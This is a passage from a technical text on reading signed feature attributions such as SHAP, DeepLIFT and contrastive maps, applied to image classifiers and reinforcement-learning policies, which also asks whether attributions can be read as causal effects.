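The match is only approximate for the large steps that SHAP and DeepLIFT use. In the three-action example, action 1 has a weighted contrast of 2 − (0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1) = −0.76 when calculated with the probabilities for the explained input, but 0 when calculated with the probabilities for the baseline.

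### Birds that look alike

Wang and Wang tested the contrasts on image networks. In their opening example, a network shown a photograph of a black-footed albatross gave that species a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. They explained both classes with GradCAM, which uses gradients to make a coarse map of the important regions. The two maps were similar, because the scores for both species depended on the same parts of the bird. Blurring the regions with negative values for "albatross" lowered the albatross probability to 0.013, when it should have raised it. Blurring regions chosen with the weighted contrast raised it to 0.835.

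They repeated the test on pictures of 200 bird species, keeping only the positive or only the negative regions and blurring the rest. The table shows the second most likely class's probability as a share of the top two classes' combined probability. It includes figures from a student replication, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025).

| Regions kept | Logit map | Weighted contrast | Logit map, replication | Weighted contrast, replication |
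|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive only | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative only | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the logit map, the model shifted toward the second class even when only the regions marked negative for that class remained, so the signs were almost useless for telling the two birds apart. With the weighted contrast, the signs did distinguish them, as hoped.

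In another test, Wang and Wang changed the pixels of 50,000 photographs very slightly in the direction given by each method. Changes along the gradient of a class's logit raised that logit, but changes along the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy more.

Eriksson and colleagues confirmed these patterns, but they had to correct the printed equations and ask for the true size of the pixel changes, which was three times the published size. Their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the original ones, so the numerical results are better supported than the heat maps.

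The mean contrast produced maps for the birds that were almost identical to the original ones. Presumably the most likely species shared features that most of the 200 species lacked, so subtracting the overall average left those features in place. DeepLIFT's centring would have the same weakness. The max contrast separates the top two classes, but their maps are then exact opposites, and a third candidate has no effect on them.

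Neither study tested DeepLIFT or SHAP, but the problem comes from explaining a single logit, so it should affect those methods' attributions too. Wang and Wang still found logit maps better for locating the object in a picture, and contrasts better for explaining the choice between classes.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

Two tests from 2017 used contrastive attributions for handwritten digits. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network that recognised 99.2% of test digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they computed each pixel's attribution for "8" minus its attribution for "3". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards "3". They did this for 1,000 images of 8s, and also tried turning 8s into 6s.

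DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backward-pass methods. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which Shrikumar and colleagues took as a sign that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on these digits.

Lundberg and Lee ran the 8-to-3 test on the same network with 20 random images. They compared SHAP and LIME with the original and newer versions of DeepLIFT, and concluded that the results favour better estimates of SHAP values. This is weak support for DeepSHAP, because they computed the SHAP values with Kernel SHAP. Some of the gap between the methods may also arise because the DeepLIFT versions explained centred logits, while SHAP and LIME explained the model's final softmax output.

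Erasing can only remove ink, so both tests check the pixels whose ink favours "8" over "3". They don't check whether the negative differences are right.

### Explaining all the probabilities at once

Contrasts between pairs become unwieldy when there are many classes, since ten classes make 45 pairs. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, give each feature a whole list of numbers, one for each class. They treat the network's probabilities as a composition, a term from statistics for positive parts of a whole in which only the ratios matter. To add two compositions, we multiply them part by part and rescale the result so that it sums to 1:

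p ⊕ q = (p₁q₁, …, p_n q_n) / Σ_k p_k q_k

The Shapley formula still works when multiplication replaces addition and division replaces subtraction. The result for each feature is called its Shapley composition. Noé and colleagues prove that no other attribution satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this arithmetic.

In the three-action example, the feature's Shapley composition is (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). Adding it to equal probabilities gives the same three numbers. Adding it to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) gives (0.611, 0.277, 0.112), so the probability of action 1 rises slightly, as found earlier. A feature with no effect has equal parts, here (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

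In a softmax network, a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that all the classes share, so multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding logits. A feature's Shapley composition is therefore the softmax of its logit SHAP values for all the classes, and needs no separate Shapley calculation. The mean-centred attributions contain the same information as the composition.

Noé and colleagues object to explaining each class separately because it is hard to see what a feature does to the whole distribution. If we explain the log-odds of each class against all the others, the running totals between the base value and the prediction may correspond to probabilities that don't add up to 1. Softmax logits avoid this second problem, since softmax turns any set of logits into valid probabilities.

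The main example is a classifier that sorts irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Each feature becomes an arrow. The arrow's length shows how strong the feature's effect is, and its direction shows which species the feature favours. For one *versicolor* flower, the lengths were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The two petal arrows pointed almost the same way. The arrow for petal length was nearly at right angles to the *virginica* direction, so petal length had almost no effect on the weight of *virginica* but helped decide between the other two species.

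With more than four classes, the arrows don't fit in one plot, so the user has to either choose which groups of classes to compare or use bar charts. The published algorithm also assumes that features are independent, and it becomes slow when there are many of them. Noé and colleagues reduced images of 64 pixels to six features before explaining them, and they present their experiments as illustrations.

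### When a value near zero hides two large effects

A value near zero can mean that a feature did nothing, or that its effects cancelled out. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, illustrate this with a network for XNOR, a function that returns 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. One way to compute it is

f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is 1 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). All the existing methods in the comparison, including both DeepLIFT rules, gave each of the two input features an attribution of zero.

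The exact Shapley values are zero too. Whichever input changes first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the other brings it back to 1. Each input therefore contributes −1 in one order and +1 in the other, which average to zero. Changing either input alone would still flip the output, but no improvement to DeepSHAP could reveal this, because the averaging is part of Shapley's formula. Dejl and colleagues' CAFE method scores positive and negative effects separately, giving each input both +1 and −1.

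In other cases, DeepSHAP produces the zero. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, the reworked version of the paper by Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), gives an example about heart attacks. Chest pain (x₁) raises the estimated risk, but pain that gets worse with breathing (x₂) points to another cause. A unit computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). With both symptoms present, the ReLU receives −0.1 and outputs 0, the same as for the baseline (0, 0). As with the earlier two-pixel unit, Rescale gives both inputs zero, while RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values, +0.45 and −0.45.

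Opposing effects can also produce large values with the wrong signs. In another example from the first paper, two features push a GELU unit strongly in opposite directions. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero. The output rises by only about 0.11, from −0.16 to −0.05. Rescale gives the features −5.66 and +5.77, while RevealCancel gives +24.56 and −24.44. RevealCancel is exact for a single unit with two opposing inputs, so both of Rescale's signs are wrong. Rescale uses the slope between two points in the dip, where the output rises as the input falls, and this reverses the signs.

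Dejl and colleagues found that 49% of the units in ordinary networks for tabular data, and 30% in transformers for such data, were inactive despite having nonzero inputs. They count these units as having conflicts, but this may overstate how common cancellation is, since a ReLU is also inactive when all its inputs push it down.

Separating the effects improved predictions of how the output changes when features change, but usually not by much. On home-equity loan data, the error was 13.81 for Rescale and 11.89 for CAFE at its middle setting. On census data, the errors were 27.58 and 27.55.

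### Reading one signed value

Suppose a plot shows a value of +2 for one feature and one action. The steps below show how to interpret this value as a statement about the network.

1. Find out which output the value explains. It may be a logit, a probability, a loss or a difference between two options. If the network's last layer is softmax, the output is probably a probability.
2. Look up the feature's value in the explained input and compare it with its values in the background set. If they are the same, the feature should get zero, whatever its role in the network.
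3. Check additivity for this input. For probabilities, also check that the feature's attributions add up to zero over all the options.
4. Put the value into a sentence: "Compared with the background set, this feature's value raised the logit of action 1 by 2, on average over orders." For a DeepSHAP value, add "by DeepSHAP's estimate".
5. If the question is why the network preferred this action to another, subtract the feature's attribution for the other action. A +2 for action 1 and a +3 for action 2 mean that the feature favoured action 2.
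6. Look at the attributions for individual baselines. If some are positive and others negative, the sign of the average depends on the mix of baselines, and a value near zero may hide large effects.
7. Replace the feature with background values, leave the others alone and run the network again. This shows the feature's effect when all the others are known, which can have the opposite sign to an exact SHAP value, as both symptoms did in the sickness score. If the two signs differ, report both.

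## What do signed attributions show about the actions of a trained policy?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, a list of features such as a robot's joint angles, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures the immediate result, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the function that maps each state to an action or to action probabilities. The return adds up the future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight:

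G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines two functions for judging a policy. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both discount future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy, estimates of V or Q, or both.

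### Four outputs, four questions

The same feature can get different attributions for an action's logit, its probability, its Q-value and the agent's return. Suppose a delivery robot must turn left or right to fetch a parcel. Its two features are the parcel's side and worth, which is 2 or 10, and all four combinations are equally likely. The robot earns the parcel's worth if it turns the correct way and nothing otherwise. The task ends after this one turn.

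In the trained policy, the logit for turning right is half the parcel's worth, plus 5 if the parcel is on the right or minus 5 if it is on the left. The logit for turning left is the same, except that the 5 is added when the parcel is on the left and subtracted when it is on the right. The robot therefore almost always turns the correct way. The table gives rounded Shapley values for its choice when a parcel worth 10 is on the right.

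| Output explained | Side | Worth | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "right" | +5 | +2 | What raised the raw score for turning right? |
| Probability of "right" | +0.5 | 0 | What made the robot likelier to turn right? |
| Q-value of "right" | +4 | +3 | What raised the expected reward for turning right? |
| Return | +5 | 0 | What did the robot need to know to earn its reward? |

The parcel's worth has an attribution of +2 for the logit and 0 for the probability because it raises both logits equally. Its attribution for the Q-value is +3 because turning right earns more when the parcel is worth more. But the parcel's worth doesn't affect which way the robot turns, so the +3 shouldn't be read as a reason for turning right.

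To attribute the return, we leave the parcel where it is and hide some features from the robot when it chooses. If the robot didn't know which side the parcel was on, it would turn right half the time and earn 5 on average, compared with 10 when it knows the side. Knowing the parcel's worth doesn't increase the return.

DeepSHAP can explain the logit, the probability and the Q-value if a network computes them. It can't explain the return directly, because the return also depends on how the environment responds.

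### A Shapley framework for agents

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour (how it acts), its outcomes (what its actions lead to) and predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier applications of Shapley values often mixed these up and never explained outcomes. Their framework, SVERL, gives each of the three its own value function and then applies the usual Shapley formula.

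For behaviour, the value function is the average probability of the action over the states that match the known features:

v(S) = Σ_{x′} p(x′ | x_S) × π(a | x′)

Here x is the explained state, x_S holds its known features, and π(a | x′) is the probability of action a in state x′. The weight p(x′ | x_S) is the fraction of the agent's time in states matching x_S that it spends in x′. For predictions, an estimate of V(x′) replaces π(a | x′). For outcomes, v(S) is the expected return from x if the agent picks its action in x using the probabilities from the first formula and follows its normal policy in every other state.

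The robot example shows why predictions and outcomes need to be treated separately. Because the robot nearly always finds the parcel, an accurate estimate of V is 10 for this state and 6 on average. SHAP attributes the whole difference of +4 to the parcel's worth and 0 to the side, yet the robot would lose half its expected return if it didn't know the side.

SVERL's behaviour and prediction values are observational, whereas DeepSHAP approximates interventional values. The two methods can therefore give different attributions for the same action probability even when neither contains an error.

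### A queen that supports every move

In games, a feature often raises the Q-values of all actions. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it lowers the Q-value of every move. Two earlier methods marked White's queen as important, one by measuring the change in the chosen move's Q-value and the other by measuring changes in the state's value and in the whole policy.

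SARFA, Puri and colleagues' method, uses softmax to turn Q-values into relative scores. It measures specificity by Δp, the drop in the chosen move's score when one piece is removed. If removing the piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, Δp is zero, because the shared change cancels, as it does in a contrastive attribution.

The relevance part discounts pieces that mainly affect the other moves. SARFA applies softmax to those moves alone and measures how much their relative scores change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The final score combines the two parts:

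K = 1 / (1 + D), score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 3 and two alternatives have Q-values of 1 each. The scores below use made-up values for three removals.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −3, −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 3, 3, 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The chosen move depends on the knight, while the pawn matters only because it makes a rival move worse. Without the relevance part, the pawn's score would be 0.48, so the discount is small here. Whether to discount the pawn at all depends on the question, since it helps explain why the program preferred the chosen move to its rival.

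Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved puzzles with or without them. Players got 57% right with no map, 72% with SARFA, 41% with the map based on state values and policies, and 25% with the map based on the chosen move's Q-value. The accompanying text describes this last map as slightly better than none, which contradicts the figures. The results show that SARFA's maps are good hints for people, but they are weaker evidence about how Stockfish reaches its moves, since a map of the pieces a human expert would consider could help just as much. SARFA's scores also run from 0 to 1, so they rank the pieces without showing whether each one supports or opposes the move.

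### When the action is a number

Many control policies output a number instead of choosing from a list. A self-driving car's network might output −1 for full left and +1 for full right. An attribution of +0.3 then means that the feature shifted the steering to the right, relative to the average output over the background set, though the car may still be turning left. If +1 meant full left instead, the same feature would get −0.3.

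A negative attribution moves an output down from its base value, but the output may still stay above the threshold that determines the action. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) studied a robot arm whose gripper opens if the fourth output is zero or more and closes if it is negative. While the arm was pushing a lever with its gripper closed, all but one of the features had negative attributions for this output. Remman and colleagues took this to mean that most of the situation favoured keeping the gripper closed. That reading fits, but negative attributions can also occur when the gripper opens. If the base value were +0.8 and the attributions added up to −0.5, the output would be +0.3 and the gripper would open.

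Numbering a list of separate actions causes a worse problem, because the sign of an attribution then depends on an arbitrary numbering. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) considers a policy with two actions coded −1 and 1, where a positive value favours the second action. This works because the average code shows how often the policy picks each action. An average of 0.4, for example, means it picks the second 70% of the time. But with nine actions numbered 0 to 8, an even mix of actions 0 and 8 averages 4, which is the number of an unrelated action. Explaining each action's probability separately avoids this problem.

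ReShap's experiments show how badly treating action numbers as quantities can fail. Qian and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games and a lunar landing task, using the learning algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. For the Atari games, a convolutional network reduced the screen to 16 features. The researchers then trained simple models to imitate each agent. Linear regression predicted the action's number and rounded it, while decision trees and logistic regression treated the actions as separate classes. The table shows each imitation's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

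| Task and agent | Actions | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, DQN | 18 | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 18 | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 4 | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 4 | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

Agreement with the original agent was a poor predictor of performance. For the DQN lander, the tree matched the agent's action in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but logistic regression earned over four times as much reward.

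These results concern the imitations, not the SHAP values. To describe which features mattered, Qian and colleagues mostly used average absolute SHAP values, which have no signs. Vertical velocity ranked first for all three landers, which is plausible, but the team did not test the attributions by changing features. In both Atari games, the A2C agent took the same action in every recorded state. Its attributions were close to zero, as they should be, because a constant output never differs from its average and so leaves no difference to divide among the features.

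### DeepSHAP in a factory

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) applies DeepSHAP to an agent that schedules production for a German maker of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product, which wait in a buffer until one of four assembly stations needs them. At each step, the agent picks the type for the next lot of 50 units.

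The network has 33 input features. Each type has four: the demand over the next 24 hours, the demand for the rest of the planning period, how long the buffer stock will last, and whether that type was made last. The remaining feature is how full the buffer is overall. The reward penalises setup work and low stock relative to demand. Fischer and colleagues rebuilt the network in PyTorch with the original weights and explained each of the 103 decisions in one week.

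Before looking at the attributions, the researchers wrote down what the signs should be. Low stock of a product or high demand for it should count towards making it, and urgent need for another product should count against making it. Having just made a product should count towards making it again, because repeating the same product avoids setup work.

DeepSHAP's signs mostly agreed with the predictions. For product 5, which the agent made most often, the values were positive when its own stock was low, when stocks of products 1, 7 and 8 were high, and when the previous lot was also product 5. High 24-hour demand for product 8 had a negative value. The signs also matched the predictions in a second week, when the agent made only products 4 and 5. Gradient × input matched the predictions less often and gave conflicting results in the second week.

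Writing down the expected signs first is better practice than explaining each plot afterwards, but the test is still fairly easy to pass. The two expectations can imply opposite signs, so one can often explain a sign that contradicts the other. Fischer and colleagues also used the agent's production record to form the expectations. For product 8, higher long-term demand for product 1 had a positive attribution, which they called unintuitive and then explained by the greater urgency of product 8.

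More fundamentally, the expectations describe what a well-trained agent should do. If this agent had learned something else, a faithful explanation would fail the test and an unfaithful one might pass. The signs could have been checked against the network itself by changing one stock level, leaving the other features alone and seeing whether the action's probability moved as predicted.

### SHAP in compressed-air control

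Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a check of this kind in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Their agent controls the compressors that supply a tool factory with air. The full system has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors. The policy network has two layers of 128 units and an LSTM. Its inputs are the air pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a demand forecast for the next one to five time steps of five seconds each. On a representative day of factory data, the agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

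Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for 120 random states against a background set of 1,024 random states. Pressure had large SHAP values, positive when it was low and negative when it was high. The demand forecast had positive values when it was high and negative values when it was low. The agent therefore ran the compressors harder when pressure was low or the demand forecast was high.

They then fed the network a range of demand forecasts while holding the pressure fixed at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. At the lower pressures, the compressor output rose with the forecast, which supports the sign of the forecast's attribution without relying on SHAP. Pressure also ranked first by average gradient over 800 random states, but in one setup the gradients and SHAP gave different orders for the forecast and the level of compressor 1.

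Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for the sum of the commands to all the compressors. By linearity, a feature's SHAP value for the sum equals the sum of its values for the separate commands, so a feature that raises one compressor's command by 0.4 and lowers another's by 0.4 has a value of zero. This could be one reason the compressor levels seemed to matter little. The fixed-speed compressor's level also tended to have negative SHAP values when that compressor was off, which Bezold and colleagues found counterintuitive and explained only tentatively.

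They also computed attributions for an agent after only five rounds of training, and the level of compressor 1 ranked as the most important feature. They conclude that attributions are informative only once an agent has learned a sensible policy. But the odd ranking may accurately describe a bad policy, which is what a developer looking for faults would want to see.

Misreading an attribution could do more harm in a power grid. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses explanations for agents that act in grid emergencies. Suppose such an agent can disconnect some customers to stop the voltage collapsing, and low voltage gets a positive attribution for that action. Any engineer would expect this sign, so its plausibility is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Varying the voltage and watching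 the action, as in the compressed-air study, would be a stronger test.

### The policy chooses its own background

An agent's actions help determine which states come next, so a background set of recorded states depends on the policy. An image classifier has no such influence on which photographs people show it.

Suppose a simple controller outputs −2 × (p − 8), where p is the pressure in bar. If p is spread evenly between 7 and 9, the average absolute SHAP value of pressure is 1. But a good controller might keep p between 7.95 and 8.05, where the average is only 0.05. Pressure then looks unimportant in data recorded from the controller's own operation, because the controller keeps it nearly constant. The random states in the compressed-air study avoid this effect, but they may give weight to situations that the agent rarely meets.

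Using recorded states as baselines doesn't prevent unrealistic splices either. In the scheduling network, eight 0/1 features show which product was made last. If the explained state has product 5 and the baseline has product 8, a splice of the two can mark both products as made last, or neither.

Remman and colleagues faced the same problem with the robot arm. Its eight features were three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. They recorded 15 episodes on the real robot, chose three moments to explain, and used the episodes that didn't include those moments as the background set. Kernel SHAP could still combine joint angles from one moment with distances from another. Since the joint angles determine where the gripper is, the angles and distances in such an input can correspond to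 different gripper positions.

One study compared Kernel SHAP with causal SHAP, which also credits a feature for its effects on other features. Causal SHAP requires the user to specify which features can influence which. The study put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and the distances, and the lever's angle last.

Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and Kernel SHAP gave more to the distances. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances made up over half of the total magnitude of Kernel SHAP's attributions for three of the four outputs. The difference makes sense because moving a joint changes the distances, so causal SHAP assigns part of the distances' credit to the joint.

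Remman and colleagues preferred the causal values because they agreed better with human intuition about the arm. They didn't test either set of values by changing features, and the causal values weren't always the more intuitive ones. At the moment of grasping, causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the least credit overall, which they called curious because the arm needs information about the lever's position. They also had to tell the software that the joints influence the gripper's opening, although this isn't necessarily true.

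### Learning attributions from the policy's own states

SVERL avoids impossible combinations of feature values by averaging only over states that the agent visits, but calculating its Shapley values exactly is impractical for most real problems. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate these values, including those that explain the agent's behaviour.

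1. Record states while the agent follows its policy.
2. Train a surrogate network to estimate v(S) by predicting the action probabilities from states with randomly hidden features.
3. Train another network to output every feature's Shapley value for any state and action, using the same weighted least squares as Kernel SHAP.
4. If the values don't add up to the required total, divide the gap equally among the features.

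Explaining outcomes requires an extra network, because hiding features in one state can change everything that happens afterwards. This network estimates the return for each combination of explained state and known features.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on versions of Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code and gets clues after each guess. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, so they could calculate exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour value function, the outcome value function and the outcome Shapley values. That corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1, which could reverse the sign of a small attribution. Errors also accumulated when one estimated network supplied the training targets for the next.

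The larger versions had 24 to 36 features, and the largest had at least 280 billion states. The network for Shapley values needed 710,000 to 780,000 training updates in each version, so the number of updates barely grew with the size of the game. Exact values were infeasible to compute, and a low training loss shows only that this network fits the estimates from the previous step. In one example from the largest version, the most informative recent guesses had positive values for the agent's next action, while a redundant first guess and the unused rows had values near zero. This pattern is plausible, but Beechey and Şimşek warn against overinterpreting it.

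They also found a way to skip the network in step 2. For each training update, they drew one recorded state that matched the known features and used the action probability in that state instead of the estimated v(S). The individual targets are noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the smallest game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of v(S).

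Because the policy determines which states occur, further training can make old explanations wrong. Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent and its explanation networks together to test whether the explanations stayed accurate. The explanation error jumped when the agent improved quickly if the networks had only one or two updates for each policy update, but stayed fairly low throughout with 10 or 50.

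## Can a SHAP value be read as a causal effect?

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant's income a SHAP value of −0.1. Someone could take this to mean any of three things:

1. Compared with the background set, this income lowered the model's score by 0.1, on average over orders.
2. If the bank typed in a higher income, the model's score would rise.
3. If the applicant earned more, they would be more likely to repay the loan.

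Only the first statement is what the SHAP value means by definition. The second is a prediction about the model, and the third is a prediction about the world. Neither follows from the statement before it, so each needs its own evidence.

Some published applied papers skip these steps. Sarpong and Commey list three claims such papers have made: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They say no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong extra assumptions. The one-unit claim fails even for a linear model. In the earlier example f = 3 + 2x₁ − x₂, the SHAP value of x₁ was +4 because x₁ was two units above its average, but raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by only 2.

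### An intervention on the program

The name "interventional" adds to the confusion, because the interventions are on the model's inputs, not on the world. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe this as assuming a flat causal graph.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In a flat causal graph, the only arrows run from the features to the output. A flat graph is correct for a program, because typing in a new income doesn't change the debts entered. It may be wrong for a person, who could use a higher income to pay off debts. DeepSHAP also assumes a flat graph.

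An exact interventional value is therefore a narrow causal statement about the program. It compares a feature's present value with its background values, and doesn't describe what happens if the feature changes from its present value to a new one.

### Would changing the input change the output?

A feature can have a positive SHAP value where the model's slope is negative, as the drug-dose example showed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked how much a user who knows nothing else about the model can learn from an attribution about the effect of a small change in a feature.

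Three models each take one feature, x. We explain the input x = 0 against a single baseline, x = 3. Each model follows one straight line up to x = 1 and another from there to x = 3.

| Model | Slope near x = 0 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 3 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| C | +1 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP value, but raising x a little raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Models A and C behave identically near x = 0, but their SHAP values have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any behaviour near the explained input can occur with any attribution.

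The proof covers every method that satisfies both additivity (called completeness in the paper) and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The example also applies to DeepSHAP, because in a network that uses only one feature, additivity alone determines that feature's attribution.

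The theorem assumes that some baselines lie outside the small range in which the user wants to know how the model behaves. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and for them the user can recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

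Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that attributions can do "no better than random guessing" when a user has to decide whether the output rises or falls as x increases. They score any rule based on the attribution by how often it is right in its worst case among rising models and in its worst case among falling ones. A coin flip is right half the time in each case, so its two scores add up to 1, and by the theorem no rule can have a higher total. The rule "a positive value means rising" scores zero in both cases, because it is wrong for models B and C. The theorem is about the worst models, so it doesn't imply that signs are wrong half the time in practice.

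To study an average case, they took models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explained the prediction at x = 1. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models. For example, with n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the slope is 2a − 1 and the SHAP value is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. The printed result restricts only the average of xⁿ over the baselines, but it also needs a condition such as the baselines averaging zero. With a single baseline of 0.9, for example, the signs differ less than 1% of the time.

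Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for these constructions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 test inputs per network. For each feature, they varied the actual value by up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. One task was to tell from the attribution whether higher or lower values gave the larger average output. The other was to tell from it whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

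SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. These results are a good reason to be cautious about using SHAP to advise people on small changes. They are weaker evidence about SHAP's intended use, which is to compare an input with baselines that may be far away. For images, the researchers also approximated SHAP by masking blocks of pixels, which is a coarse way to explain individual pixels.

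Their remedy is to ask the model directly. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds L, and we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. They give a test that tries n random values of the feature. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. For a single feature, though, this check takes less computation than most SHAP explanations.

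*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with direct interventions on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activations into simpler parts. Most of the associations between attributions and causal effects were no longer significant after statistical correction. Agreement among attribution methods did not predict whether they agreed with the interventions. SHAP attributions for individual inputs did retain some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect, but this advantage disappeared when the attributions were averaged over inputs.

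### Why do customers who report more bugs renew?

Even when changing an input would move the model's output as expected, making the same change in the world may not affect the real outcome. The SHAP library's own documentation includes a good example in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues.

One study simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a set of decision trees to predict who would renew. The simulation defined the true effect of each feature, so the SHAP values could be compared with it.

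| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more likely to renew | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, less likely to renew | Small and positive |
| Ad spending | More spending, more likely to renew | None |
| Sales calls | More calls, more likely to renew | Positive, but larger than SHAP suggests |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more likely to renew | Positive, as SHAP suggests |

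Customers who report more bugs really are more likely to renew, so the model correctly uses the number of reports to predict renewals. But adding bugs to the product would cause some customers to leave.

The pattern for bugs comes from confounding, in which a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome. Here that factor is how much a customer needs the product. Customers who need it more report more of the bugs they find and renew more often. Need also explains the pattern for discounts, because sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. The data contain no measure of need, so the model picks up its influence through features correlated with it.

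The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or have had a recent upgrade, and both of these affect renewal. Ad spending is therefore a proxy for them, and the model can use it as a summary of the two even though it has all three features. A model from another training run might use product use and upgrades directly, which would change the SHAP values although nothing about the customers had changed.

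*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The earlier models f = x₁ and f = x₂, where the two features are always equal, show the conflict. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable across equally accurate models. A ranking that doesn't order the two features is incomplete.

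Sales calls illustrate mediation, in which a feature acts through another feature. Each call counts as an interaction with the customer, and interactions encourage renewal. When the model includes both features, they share the credit. In the simulation's code, before scaling, one call adds 0.005 to the renewal score directly, 0.015 through interactions and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Most of a call's effect is therefore indirect. When Dillon and colleagues trained another model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values were closer to the true effect.

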